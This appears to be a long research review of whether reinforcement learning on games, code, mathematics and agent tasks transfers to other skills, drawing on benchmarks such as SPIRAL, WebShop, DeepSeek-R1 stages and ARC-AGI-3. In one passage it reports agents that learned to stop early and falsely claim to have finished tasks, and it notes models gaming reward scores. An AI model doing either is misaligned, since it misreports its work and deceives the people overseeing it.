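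The multiplication also applies to lost games. A lost game with an advantage of −1.4 keeps its full penalty if the reasoning is perfectly abstract, and gets no penalty if the reasoning is tied to the game. The first part of the formula therefore makes the model learn more from games it played with abstract reasoning, but favours abstraction only if it helps the model win.

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and compared it with their own run of SPIRAL:

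| Test | Before | SPIRAL, their run | STRATAGEM without progression | STRATAGEM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 65.8 | 71.0 | 74.6 | 76.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 52.5 | 60.0 |
| GPQA | 30.6 | 36.4 | 37.2 | 38.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 53.9 | 56.9 | 57.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.9 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 77.9 |

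Training on games raised programming scores by about 10 points with either method, so its benefits aren't limited to mathematics. But the evidence that STRATAGEM works better than SPIRAL is weak. On the eight tests that both studies used, STRATAGEM averages 43.3 and Feng and colleagues' run of SPIRAL averages 37.5, but Liu and colleagues reported 44.5 for SPIRAL with the same starting model. The re-run may have been at a disadvantage because Feng and colleagues used two older graphics processors, while Liu and colleagues used eight newer ones.

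The ablation in the fourth column removes the progression score. The largest differences are two problems on the 2024 AIME and three on the AMC. Feng and colleagues didn't test the progression score without the transferability score. Comparing the third and fourth columns indirectly tests the transferability score, which seems to help a little, although this depends on the same doubtful run of SPIRAL.

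Human judges gave STRATAGEM's reasoning an average of 4.06 out of 5 for abstraction, compared with 3.24 for SPIRAL's. This confirms that the model learned to write in the style GPT-4 was scoring, but doesn't show that the style caused the better results in mathematics. STRATAGEM also beat SPIRAL on unfamiliar games by 8 to 20 percentage points, though with only ten matches of each game.

*MARO* (2026), which trained models in simulated social settings with several agents, also reports gains in mathematics and instruction following. Complex settings helped more than simple ones. Gains on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were modest.

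### Strategic play after training on other subjects

The most direct test of strategic transfer would be to train copies of one model on mathematics or code alone, then have the copies and the original bargain or play multiplayer games against the same opponents. Published tests of this kind appear to be rare, if any exist. The available evidence mostly comes from comparing finished models.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBench*, had models play ten games, including Connect-4, an auction, a negotiation and Kuhn poker. They measured each model's performance as:

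relative advantage = (own score − opponent's score) ÷ (own score + opponent's score)

A model scores zero if it matches its opponent and −0.20 if it takes 40% of the points. Against GPT-3.5, the 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama scored −0.01, while the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 scored −0.20. Duan and colleagues concluded that pretraining on code greatly benefits strategic reasoning. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still relies on their study for this claim.

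The evidence is much weaker than that, partly because the models differ in size and later training as well as in code training. In a comparison of DeepSeek models, the coding model scored −0.03, only slightly better than a general model ten times its size (−0.05) and one of about its own size (−0.08). On games without chance or hidden information, the coding model did worse than both. Asking Code Llama to reason step by step lowered its score from −0.01 to −0.09, which is hard to explain if its advantage came from better reasoning.

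Chat training may account for some of the differences. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to stay silent or testify against the other. Each player always does better by testifying, but both do better if both stay silent than if both testify. GPT-4 stayed silent more often than Code Llama, and Duan and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences had made it more cooperative. A model that understands the strategy can still lose points in such a game by cooperating.

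SPIRAL also tested an instruction-tuned model that hadn't been through its game training. This model won 57.6% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash on average, almost as many as the model trained on all three games (59.5%) and far more than the base model (18.7%). In the negotiation game it won 46.2%, compared with 39.1% for a model trained only on that game. General training after pretraining can therefore improve simple strategic play about as much as practising the games does. But that training covers many subjects, so the result is only weak evidence about mathematics or code in particular. The base model also won less often than random play in tic-tac-toe and poker, which suggests that it often made illegal moves. Much of the gap between it and the other models may therefore come from errors in format.

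Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, came closest to a controlled test, but used economics instead of mathematics or code. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 868 worked solutions, then trained it with GRPO on 1,800 problems. The model never played a game in training. Afterwards it played ten simple games against itself, 20 times each, and reached a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice, in 69% of plays, up from 59%. Two of the ten games accounted for about three quarters of the gain.

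The model's average win rate against GPT-4o-mini on the GTBench games rose from 49% to 56%. With ten matches of each game, chance could easily produce a difference of seven wins in 100. In negotiation, the model went from winning seven of ten matches to winning nine.

The economics problems also covered strategies for repeated games and the equilibria of payoff tables. The games therefore differed from the training more in form than in subject, so any improvement is closer to near transfer than to far transfer.

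The same study compared DeepSeek's reasoning model, before any economics training, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a similar-sized model without long reasoning. The DeepSeek model did better in five of the ten different games and worse in four, including poker and Nim. It won seven of ten negotiations, while the Qwen model won none. In Nim, a game about removing objects from piles, it lost all ten matches, while the Qwen model won seven. Nim has an exact mathematical solution, so if skill at mathematics carried over easily to play, one would expect the DeepSeek model to have done better.

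Reaching an equilibrium more often isn't always an improvement, either. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players testify at equilibrium. Zhou, Wang and colleagues cite a finding by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues that models with stronger reasoning can cooperate less when a group has to pay for something that benefits everyone. A test of strategic transfer would therefore need to measure how well every player did, as well as how closely the play matched theory.

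Developers who want a model to negotiate better can train it on negotiation directly. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small models this way, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In a resource-division game, the share of matches in which the model conceded too much fell from 17.3% to 13.6%, and the share in which it strongly protected its own interests rose from 17.3% to 24.2%.

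## Agents trained in one environment and tested in others

An agent is a language model that takes an action, sees the result and acts again, until it finishes a task or runs out of steps. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) describes training three kinds of agent. One fixes software bugs, another researches hard questions on the web, and the third carries out everyday instructions, such as placing an order or moving money between accounts. The research agent writes out its reasoning, sends a query to a search engine, reads the results, and reasons again before choosing its next step.

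Agent tasks are harder to learn from than single questions. What an agent reads depends on what it did earlier, so one bad action can ruin the rest of an attempt. The reward usually comes only at the end, sometimes after 50 actions. If an agent searches a shop well but then buys the wrong item, GRPO makes both the good searches and the bad purchase less likely.

An agent trained in one environment might learn habits that help in others, such as writing commands in the right form, persisting after a failure, checking its work or planning ahead. It might also learn tricks that work only in the training environment.

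### Training on software repair alone

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues at Meta made an early claim, in *SWE-RL* (2025), that reinforcement learning on real software work improves reasoning in general. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on bug reports from GitHub. The model read a report and the full text of the relevant files, reasoned about the fault and wrote its edits. It had no tools and couldn't run the program, so this was still training on single questions.

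The reward was −1 if the edits had the wrong format. Otherwise it ranged from 0 to 1, depending on how closely the text of the edits matched the fix the project's developers had accepted. A correct fix written differently could therefore score badly. But when the researchers rewarded only exact matches, the model almost never received a reward.

The trained model solved 41.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, after generating 500 possible fixes for each and using tests to choose among them. With the right files supplied and only one attempt, it solved 34.8%, compared with 5.4% for the original Llama. Much of that gain is a format effect. Only 12.2% of the original model's edits had the right format, and about 44% of those worked. After training, 95.6% had the right format and about 36% of those worked. (The original model may have managed the format mainly on easier problems, so this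 doesn't mean that training made it worse at repair.)

Wei and colleagues then tested the model on other tasks, alongside a version of Llama fine-tuned on written solutions to the same kind of problem, mixed with general coding and conversation data:

| Test | Original Llama | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval+ (short programs) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, from instructions | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
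| BigCodeBench-Hard, completing code | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| CruxEval, finding the input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CruxEval, predicting the output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Only the CruxEval gains, of 11 and 14 points, are clearly large enough to matter. CruxEval also tests a skill close to the one trained, since a model has to work out what a program does before it can repair it. In mathematics, the gain shrinks from 10.5 points to 2.8 when the grader also accepts answers in a box, so about three quarters of it comes from how the answers are formatted. The HumanEval+ gain is six problems out of 164, and the other scores hardly changed.

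Wei and colleagues also write that the SFT model did worse than the original on average. That depends on how the mathematics answers are graded. If the five kinds of task count equally, the SFT model is about 1.3 points worse with strict grading and 0.7 points better with lenient grading.

### Four simulated environments

Tests of single questions can't show whether an agent's skills carry over to other work that involves acting. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, tested this in four simulated environments, all described to the model in text:

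- WebShop is an online shop where the agent looks for a product that fits a request.
- ALFWorld is a house where the agent does chores, using commands such as "open fridge".
- SciWorld is a laboratory with similar commands but longer and harder tasks.
- Sokoban is the box-pushing puzzle, here with a single box.

The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, almost always failed in WebShop and SciWorld. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it first on examples from every environment except Sokoban. They then trained a separate copy in each environment for 150 updates and repeated the experiment three times. These are the success rates, in percent:

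| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every copy of the model improved by at least 20 points in the environment it was trained in and got worse in all the others. Training in a similar environment didn't help. Training on household chores lowered success in the laboratory more than training on box puzzles or shopping did, even though chores are more like the laboratory tasks.

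The researchers also tested a model that had not been fine-tuned and had practiced in WebShop for only 20 updates. Training that model in ALFWorld or Sokoban cut its WebShop success from 34.4% to about 15%. The fine-tuned model lost only 4 points in WebShop after Sokoban training. Fine-tuning on examples from an environment seems to protect skill there, but it may make other skills easier to lose. The model without fine-tuning got slightly better at Sokoban after training elsewhere, while the fine-tuned model, which had seen no Sokoban examples, got worse.

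### Predicting the losses

Some environments did less damage than others, and Liu, Guan and colleagues looked for properties that might explain why. They settled on "state information richness", which is the amount of text an agent has to read at each step, and "planning complexity", which they measured by the average number of steps in an attempt, counting any failure as 50 steps.

| Trained in | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Average loss elsewhere (points) |
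| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 |

Neither property alone puts the environments in the right order, and four environments are too few to establish a pattern. The step counts for SciWorld, Sokoban and ALFWorld differ by only two. The researchers describe this evidence as indicative rather than conclusive.

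How much a model learns in its own environment also affects how much it loses in others. The ALFWorld copy gained the most in its own environment and lost the most elsewhere, while the SciWorld copy gained and lost the least. With longer training, the SciWorld copy's gain roughly doubled and its average loss elsewhere rose from 2.2 to 4.0 points. But the size of the gain doesn't fully explain the loss, because a Sokoban copy trained for twice as long gained more than the ALFWorld copy and lost less, at 4.7 points.

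To test the first property directly, the researchers added irrelevant text to what the agent read in half of its attempts. In ALFWorld, for example, the text might mention that a wall is blue. Of the 15 scores in other environments, 11 rose, three fell and one stayed the same. The added text therefore reduced the damage from training, but only one of the 15 scores was higher than the starting model's, so there was almost no real transfer.

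### Reasoning before each action

Liu, Guan and colleagues also trained and tested agents that acted without first writing any reasoning. Reasoning wasn't always necessary in ALFWorld itself. With the model that hadn't been through the fine-tuning, the agent that reasoned succeeded 73.0% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the agent that didn't.

The difference appeared when these two agents moved to other environments. In WebShop, the agent that reasoned still succeeded 15.2% of the time, compared with 0.8% for the other. With the fine-tuned model, the figures were 30.5% and 1.0%. Across all the published comparisons outside the training environment, reasoning came out ahead in 13 of 17. Three of the four exceptions were tests on Sokoban. (The study's summary percentages include falls of over 200%, which are impossible for a success rate, so the raw scores are a better guide.)

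An agent that acts without first writing out its reasoning can learn to match each situation to a command, which works only where the situations and commands stay the same. Writing out the reasoning may keep the agent using more general knowledge, such as what a shopper wants. But the researchers switched reasoning off in both training and testing, so the experiment can't show whether the agents without it failed in WebShop because of what they learned in ALFWorld or simply because the task needs some reasoning.

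### Small gains from a different starting point

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran a similar experiment and mostly found gains. They used WebShop and ALFWorld, along with SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items from recipes, as in the game Minecraft) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

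| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

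The average gain was about 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere. Fifteen of the 20 scores elsewhere rose.

Training in ALFWorld raised WebShop success by about 6 points in Xi and colleagues' study but lowered it in both of Liu, Guan and colleagues' experiments. Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the disagreement. Liu, Guan and colleagues had just trained their model on WebShop, so further training could weaken that new skill. Xi and colleagues' model had no such training and could improve by learning how to act as an agent. The BabyAI scores fit this explanation, because training in any of the other four environments raised them by 6 to 13 points, even though those environments have little in common beyond requiring the model to act as an agent.

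The largest gain in an environment the model wasn't trained on came from training on SearchQA, which raised WebShop success by 18 points. This gain seems to come specifically from learning to search. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the original model pasted the shopper's whole request into the search bar, while the trained one searched for the important details and picked out the right product from the results.

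The largest loss was also in WebShop, where the success rate fell from 28.6% to 10.3% after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues say this happened because BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the agent came to depend on the list. But their smaller 3-billion-parameter model improved from 15.3% to 28.4% in WebShop after the same training. Either the explanation applies only to the larger model or results vary a lot between training runs.

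A developer who wants an agent to work in two environments can train it in both. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, the larger model scored 82.5% in TextCraft, slightly more than after training in TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score hardly changed.

Losses can extend beyond agent tasks. The Chinese technology company Tencent trained a search agent for its Yuanbao assistant. According to *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), reinforcement learning on search alone made a smaller version of the model better at searching but worse on most general tests, especially in mathematics, science and logic. Tencent added a second stage of training in which separate expert models for mathematics, code, logic and science scored the agent's own answers token by token. It reports that the final model beat the original on a broad range of general tests, but those gains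 came from training on the other subjects, not from transfer.

None of these experiments trains an agent on code and tests it on office work or web research. The closest evidence is from *To Mix or To Merge*, where reinforcement learning on code barely changed the score on a tool-use test.

### A tool-call habit that looked like skill

To use a tool, a model has to write a call in an exact format, usually the tool's name and its settings inside brackets. A model that can't do this will fail at every agent task, however well it reasons, so learning the format may make a model look more capable than it is.

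*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) compared two small Spanish-language models for computer security. They scored 0.660 and 0.650 on a test of tool use. But the test looked for keywords, so a model could earn credit by mentioning a tool in an ordinary sentence.

Santillana then gave each model examples from its own training data and checked whether it wrote a usable tool call. The smaller model, with 662 million parameters, succeeded on all six examples. The larger one, with 1.1 billion, failed on every example at every stage of training that Santillana tested, even though it had a training phase of about 6 billion tokens meant to teach tool use and the smaller model did not.

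About 65% of the smaller model's pretraining data was code and technical text, while the larger model trained mostly on web pages. Tool calls look a lot like code, and Santillana attributes the difference in performance to familiarity with that format rather than to better reasoning. The models also differed in size and training order, so the comparison can't prove that code was the cause.

Even the smaller model's correct tool calls were partly habit. When test questions mentioned a command or a known security flaw but didn't require a tool, it answered only 9% of them without calling one. The larger model lacked this habit, but only about three hours of training on one graphics processor raised its rate of well-formed calls from 10% to 96% on its training examples. It then passed 54% of 238 new prompts, compared with 43% for the smaller model.

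Similar effects could explain some of the fastest gains in agent training. In Liu, Guan and colleagues' study, 20 updates raised Llama's success rate on WebShop from almost zero to 34.4%. The model was probably learning how to use the shop's commands more than how to choose products.

### Which habits carry over

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found much broader transfer than the other studies. Its agents worked in a terminal, a window where the user controls a computer by typing commands. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of this work, then used reinforcement learning on about 800 tasks in debugging and system administration. Success on new tasks of eight kinds rose from 32.3% to 49.2%, not far below the 53.9% reached by an agent trained on all eight. On the six kinds that the first agent hadn't trained on, such as data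 processing and security, success rose by about 17 points on average, slightly more than on the two kinds it had trained on.

All eight kinds of task use the same terminal and many of the same commands, but in Xi and colleagues' experiment the commands changed from one environment to the next, and the average gain was much smaller. Tool-use habits therefore seem to carry over well to new subjects if the tools stay the same, but less well if the tools change. Searching is a partial exception, because training in SearchQA also helped the model in a shopping environment.

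Yao and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mainly changes how an agent chooses among skills it already has. They had GPT-5.4 record which of 60 skills, such as installing a package, each attempt used. Skills that appeared together before reinforcement learning still tended to do so afterwards (a correlation of 0.83), but the agent used quite different skills on the same task than it had before (0.27). The second figure may exaggerate the change, because even an unchanged model can approach a task differently on a second try.

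Agents that checked their work before finishing succeeded more often, so the researchers also tried giving extra reward for checking. The agents then checked more but didn't succeed more often. Checking may be a sign that an attempt is going well rather than a cause of success, or the agents may have learned to check only superficially.

The other adjustment worked better. When a step's command and result both closely resembled those of an earlier step, the researchers subtracted 0.05 from the advantage of every token in the later step. Agents then repeated themselves less and succeeded more often. Persistence helps only if the agent tries something new, and agents don't always do this in a new environment. In one of Xi and colleagues' examples, an agent trained in ALFWorld kept sending nearly identical searches in SearchQA until it failed, while an agent trained in SearchQA made its searches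 more specific and recovered.

Bad habits can also carry over. In another experiment, Yao and colleagues gave agents partial credit for passing some of a task's tests. Agents that had first been fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples learned to stop early and claim they had finished. Their scores rose on tasks like those in training and fell on other benchmarks.

The evidence for transfer of planning is the weakest. Sokoban requires more looking ahead than most of these tasks, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. With extra training, Liu, Guan and colleagues' fine-tuned model learned to solve over 80% of its Sokoban puzzles, but it still did worse than the starting model at shopping, household chores and laboratory work. Its success on the longer laboratory tasks, where a general ability to plan should have been most likely to help, fell from 18.0% to 9.7%.

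## What the large commercial systems show

Most of the agents in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Commercial systems are much larger and have trained on many subjects, usually with data that their developers keep secret. DeepSeek-R1 is a partial exception. In January 2025, DeepSeek published an account of how it made the model. A revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the journal *Nature* that September. Both versions give test scores for each stage of training.

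### Five models from one base

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, and made five models from it:

- R1-Zero trained by reinforcement learning alone, on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A program rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required tags.
- Dev1 learned from a few thousand worked solutions. R1-Zero wrote the originals, and human annotators and another model made them easier to read.
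- Dev2 was Dev1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.
- Dev3 learned from about 800,000 examples. Three quarters were mathematics and code, and about 178,000 were general requests such as writing and translation.
- R1, the finished model, was Dev3 after 1,700 more updates of reinforcement learning. The first 1,300 used only reasoning problems. The last 400 added general requests, with reward models scoring the answers.

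According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer version of the paper, Dev1 and Dev3 both restarted from the base model. The table therefore allows direct before-and-after comparisons only from Dev1 to Dev2 and from Dev3 to R1. The last column shows DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, which has the same base.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
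| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 39.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 36.2 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 | 1,134 |
| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 59.1 |
| FRAMES (long documents) | 82.3 | 78.5 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 82.5 | 73.3 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 | 70.0 |
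| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 | 85.5 |

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems was enough to produce nearly all of R1's mathematical ability. It raised the AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9, and the finished R1 scored only 1.9 points higher. DeepSeek thinks this was possible because the base model was pretrained on a lot of mathematics and code, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

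R1-Zero also did well on two tests outside mathematics and code. It beat the finished R1 on GPQA's science questions, but this may not be transfer, because DeepSeek's reasoning data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. FRAMES, a test of answering questions about long documents, is better evidence because nothing in the description of the reasoning data resembles it. R1-Zero scored 9 points higher on it than DeepSeek-V3, though some of that lead may come from thinking at length before answering, regardless of which subject the model learned this from.

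The reasoning data also included 15,000 logic problems, among them zebra puzzles and number games. DeepSeek doesn't mention planning puzzles, so the 157 that R1 solved in Corrêa and colleagues' test may be a case of transfer. But DeepSeek gives only examples of the logic problems, so the data may have included planning puzzles too.

Instruction following, however, barely improved with reinforcement learning on reasoning, which raised Dev1's IFEval score by 0.3 points. The larger gains came with the worked solutions, the 800,000 examples and the final stage, and even then R1 scored slightly below DeepSeek-V3.

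### Where the writing ability came from

*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says that R1 is remarkably good at creative writing even though most of its reinforcement learning was in reasoning domains. The paper presents this as evidence that training on checkable tasks carries over to other fields.

The scores for each stage don't support this well. The closest tests in the table to creative writing are AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which measure it only loosely because they cover many kinds of request. From Dev1 to Dev2, when the model trained only on reasoning, its AlpacaEval score rose by 5.7 points and its Arena-Hard score fell by 3.8. In the final stage, which included general requests, the scores rose by 25.5 and 16.7 points respectively. Guo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning had limited influence on user-preference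 tests, and they describe R1-Zero as limited at writing.

The final stage doesn't fully isolate the effect of the general requests, because the first 1,300 of its 1,700 updates used reasoning problems alone. Those updates may have had an effect of their own. Guo and colleagues call the gains in code and mathematics marginal, but the model's Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than in any earlier stage. They don't give scores from just before the general requests began, so the AlpacaEval gain could have come before then. That seems unlikely, because the previous round of reasoning training did little to raise the score on that test.

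The general training was also close to what the tests measure. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared using Arena-Hard's judging format. It then trained R1 to write answers that this reward model scored highly. R1's high Arena-Hard score is therefore nearer to an in-domain gain than to transfer from mathematics.

R1-Zero's low scores may be misleading too. For these tests, DeepSeek showed the judge only the final part of each response, without the thinking. On reasoning problems, R1-Zero put only the answer in that part. If it did the same on open-ended requests, the judge had little text to score, and much of Dev1's higher score is due to format. A few thousand solutions seem unlikely to have taught the model to write.

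R1 scored 17.6 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on AlpacaEval and 6.8 points higher on Arena-Hard. DeepSeek used similar preference data for both models, so transfer may explain some of the difference. Long reasoning may have helped R1 make better use of the preference training, although the two models' training differed in other ways.

Zeng and colleagues tested this more directly by training two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base for 450 updates each. They trained one on mathematics and science problems alone, and the other on the same kinds of problem plus ordinary chat requests. A reward model scored the answers to the chat requests.

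| Test | Reasoning only | Reasoning and chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 67.4 | 67.5 |
| GPQA | 48.9 | 48.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 71.5 | 84.8 |

Adding the chat requests left the reasoning scores almost unchanged and raised Arena-Hard by 13.3 points. Zeng and colleagues conclude that training only on checkable tasks doesn't carry over well to broader ones, which is hard to reconcile with what they write about R1. However, they give no score for the base model, so their experiment doesn't rule out that reasoning training also helped. In *Where and What to Reward?*, mathematics training alone more than doubled a smaller Qwen model's Arena-Hard score.

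Zeng and colleagues also tested the model that Huan and colleagues had trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. It scored 76.9 on Arena-Hard but only 1.2 out of 10 on WritingBench, a test of writing. Their own model of the same size scored 8.5 on WritingBench. A score of 1.2 is suspiciously low for a model that does reasonably well with other open-ended requests, so many of its answers may have been too short or in the wrong form. Either way, mathematics training didn't make the model usable for writing.

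Training on chat requests alone also worked badly. The model learned to get higher scores from the reward model without reasoning better, and Zeng and colleagues stopped after about 150 updates. Similarly, when DeepSeek trained for longer with the helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, so it used general requests for only 400 updates. Both teams got good results by combining the two kinds of training, so reasoning practice may help a model learn to write even if it can't replace writing practice.

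### Games without instructions

No such table of stages exists for newer commercial models, so outsiders have to judge from the finished systems. The most striking recent improvement is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games from ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs tests of AI. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what its actions do and what the goal is, then reach that goal through a series of levels. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

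*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark meant to test how efficiently a system learns new skills in unfamiliar surroundings. It measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs. People can solve all of the games. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not chosen for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

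When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was released in March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two set-ups use different "harnesses", the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize ran Astra with both at six levels of reasoning effort:

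| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning off in OpenAI's harness than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. With reasoning off, OpenAI's harness should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit probably came from keeping more of the game's history. This resembles a format effect, because the score changed a lot while the model stayed the same.

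The choice of harness also makes it easy to compare models wrongly. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, a very large improvement on the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

### What could explain the improvement

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of this came from training on code and mathematics. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model act as people intend), which covers almost everything a developer does. Astra may also have practised on games. ARC Prize keeps some ARC-AGI-3 games back for scoring but has published others, and practice on similar games could help. According to the paper on the benchmark, earlier versions became easier to overfit as developers' training data expanded to target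 them.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results give reason to doubt that mathematics alone was responsible. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old open problem in mathematics, yet it did badly on these games. OpenAI blamed the harness. When OpenAI preserved Sol's reasoning and condensed long conversations, its score tripled, and it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Sol could therefore do more than its official score suggested, but despite its ability in research mathematics, it had trouble when it had to manage its own notes.

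Keeping track may have been the main difficulty for earlier models as well. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that learns nothing from training. It records the situations it has reached and systematically explores further from them. On a preview version with six games, it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels, far more than the best language models of the time. A player can therefore finish many levels by systematic searching, without much insight into the game.

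With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A program that tries everything would need far more, so Astra didn't win that way.

There are signs that coding skill contributed. Astra wrote its notes in its own compact, code-like shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned. In a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, it could also run programs. In the maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. It checked the programs' predictions against what happened. For other games, it wrote search algorithms and planners.

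A model that can write a program that plans doesn't have to become a better planner itself, which is the effect most transfer experiments look for. Training a model to write good software also teaches it to write such programs. But this approach requires describing the situation in code, which was possible here because, as ARC Prize acknowledges, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The notes and programs also don't show where Astra learned to explore an unfamiliar game, and writing a planner is of limited use until the player knows the goal.

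### Skills that developers say they didn't train

Developers know what they trained their models on, so their statements could help where outside tests can't. The clearest recent example concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to a limited group of organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic didn't train the model on security tasks, and attributes its skills to training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously.

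The model's security skills are real. The UK government's AI Security Institute found the model better than earlier ones. It could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. However, it may not have been unique. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of security benchmarks.

It is harder to establish where the skills came from. Anthropic hasn't published an experiment that compares Mythos with a copy trained without the coding tasks. *Claude Mythos #3*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that Mythos is also larger than the company's Opus and Sonnet models, so some of the improvement may come from size. Even a model given no security tasks in its later training has probably read plenty about security in pretraining.

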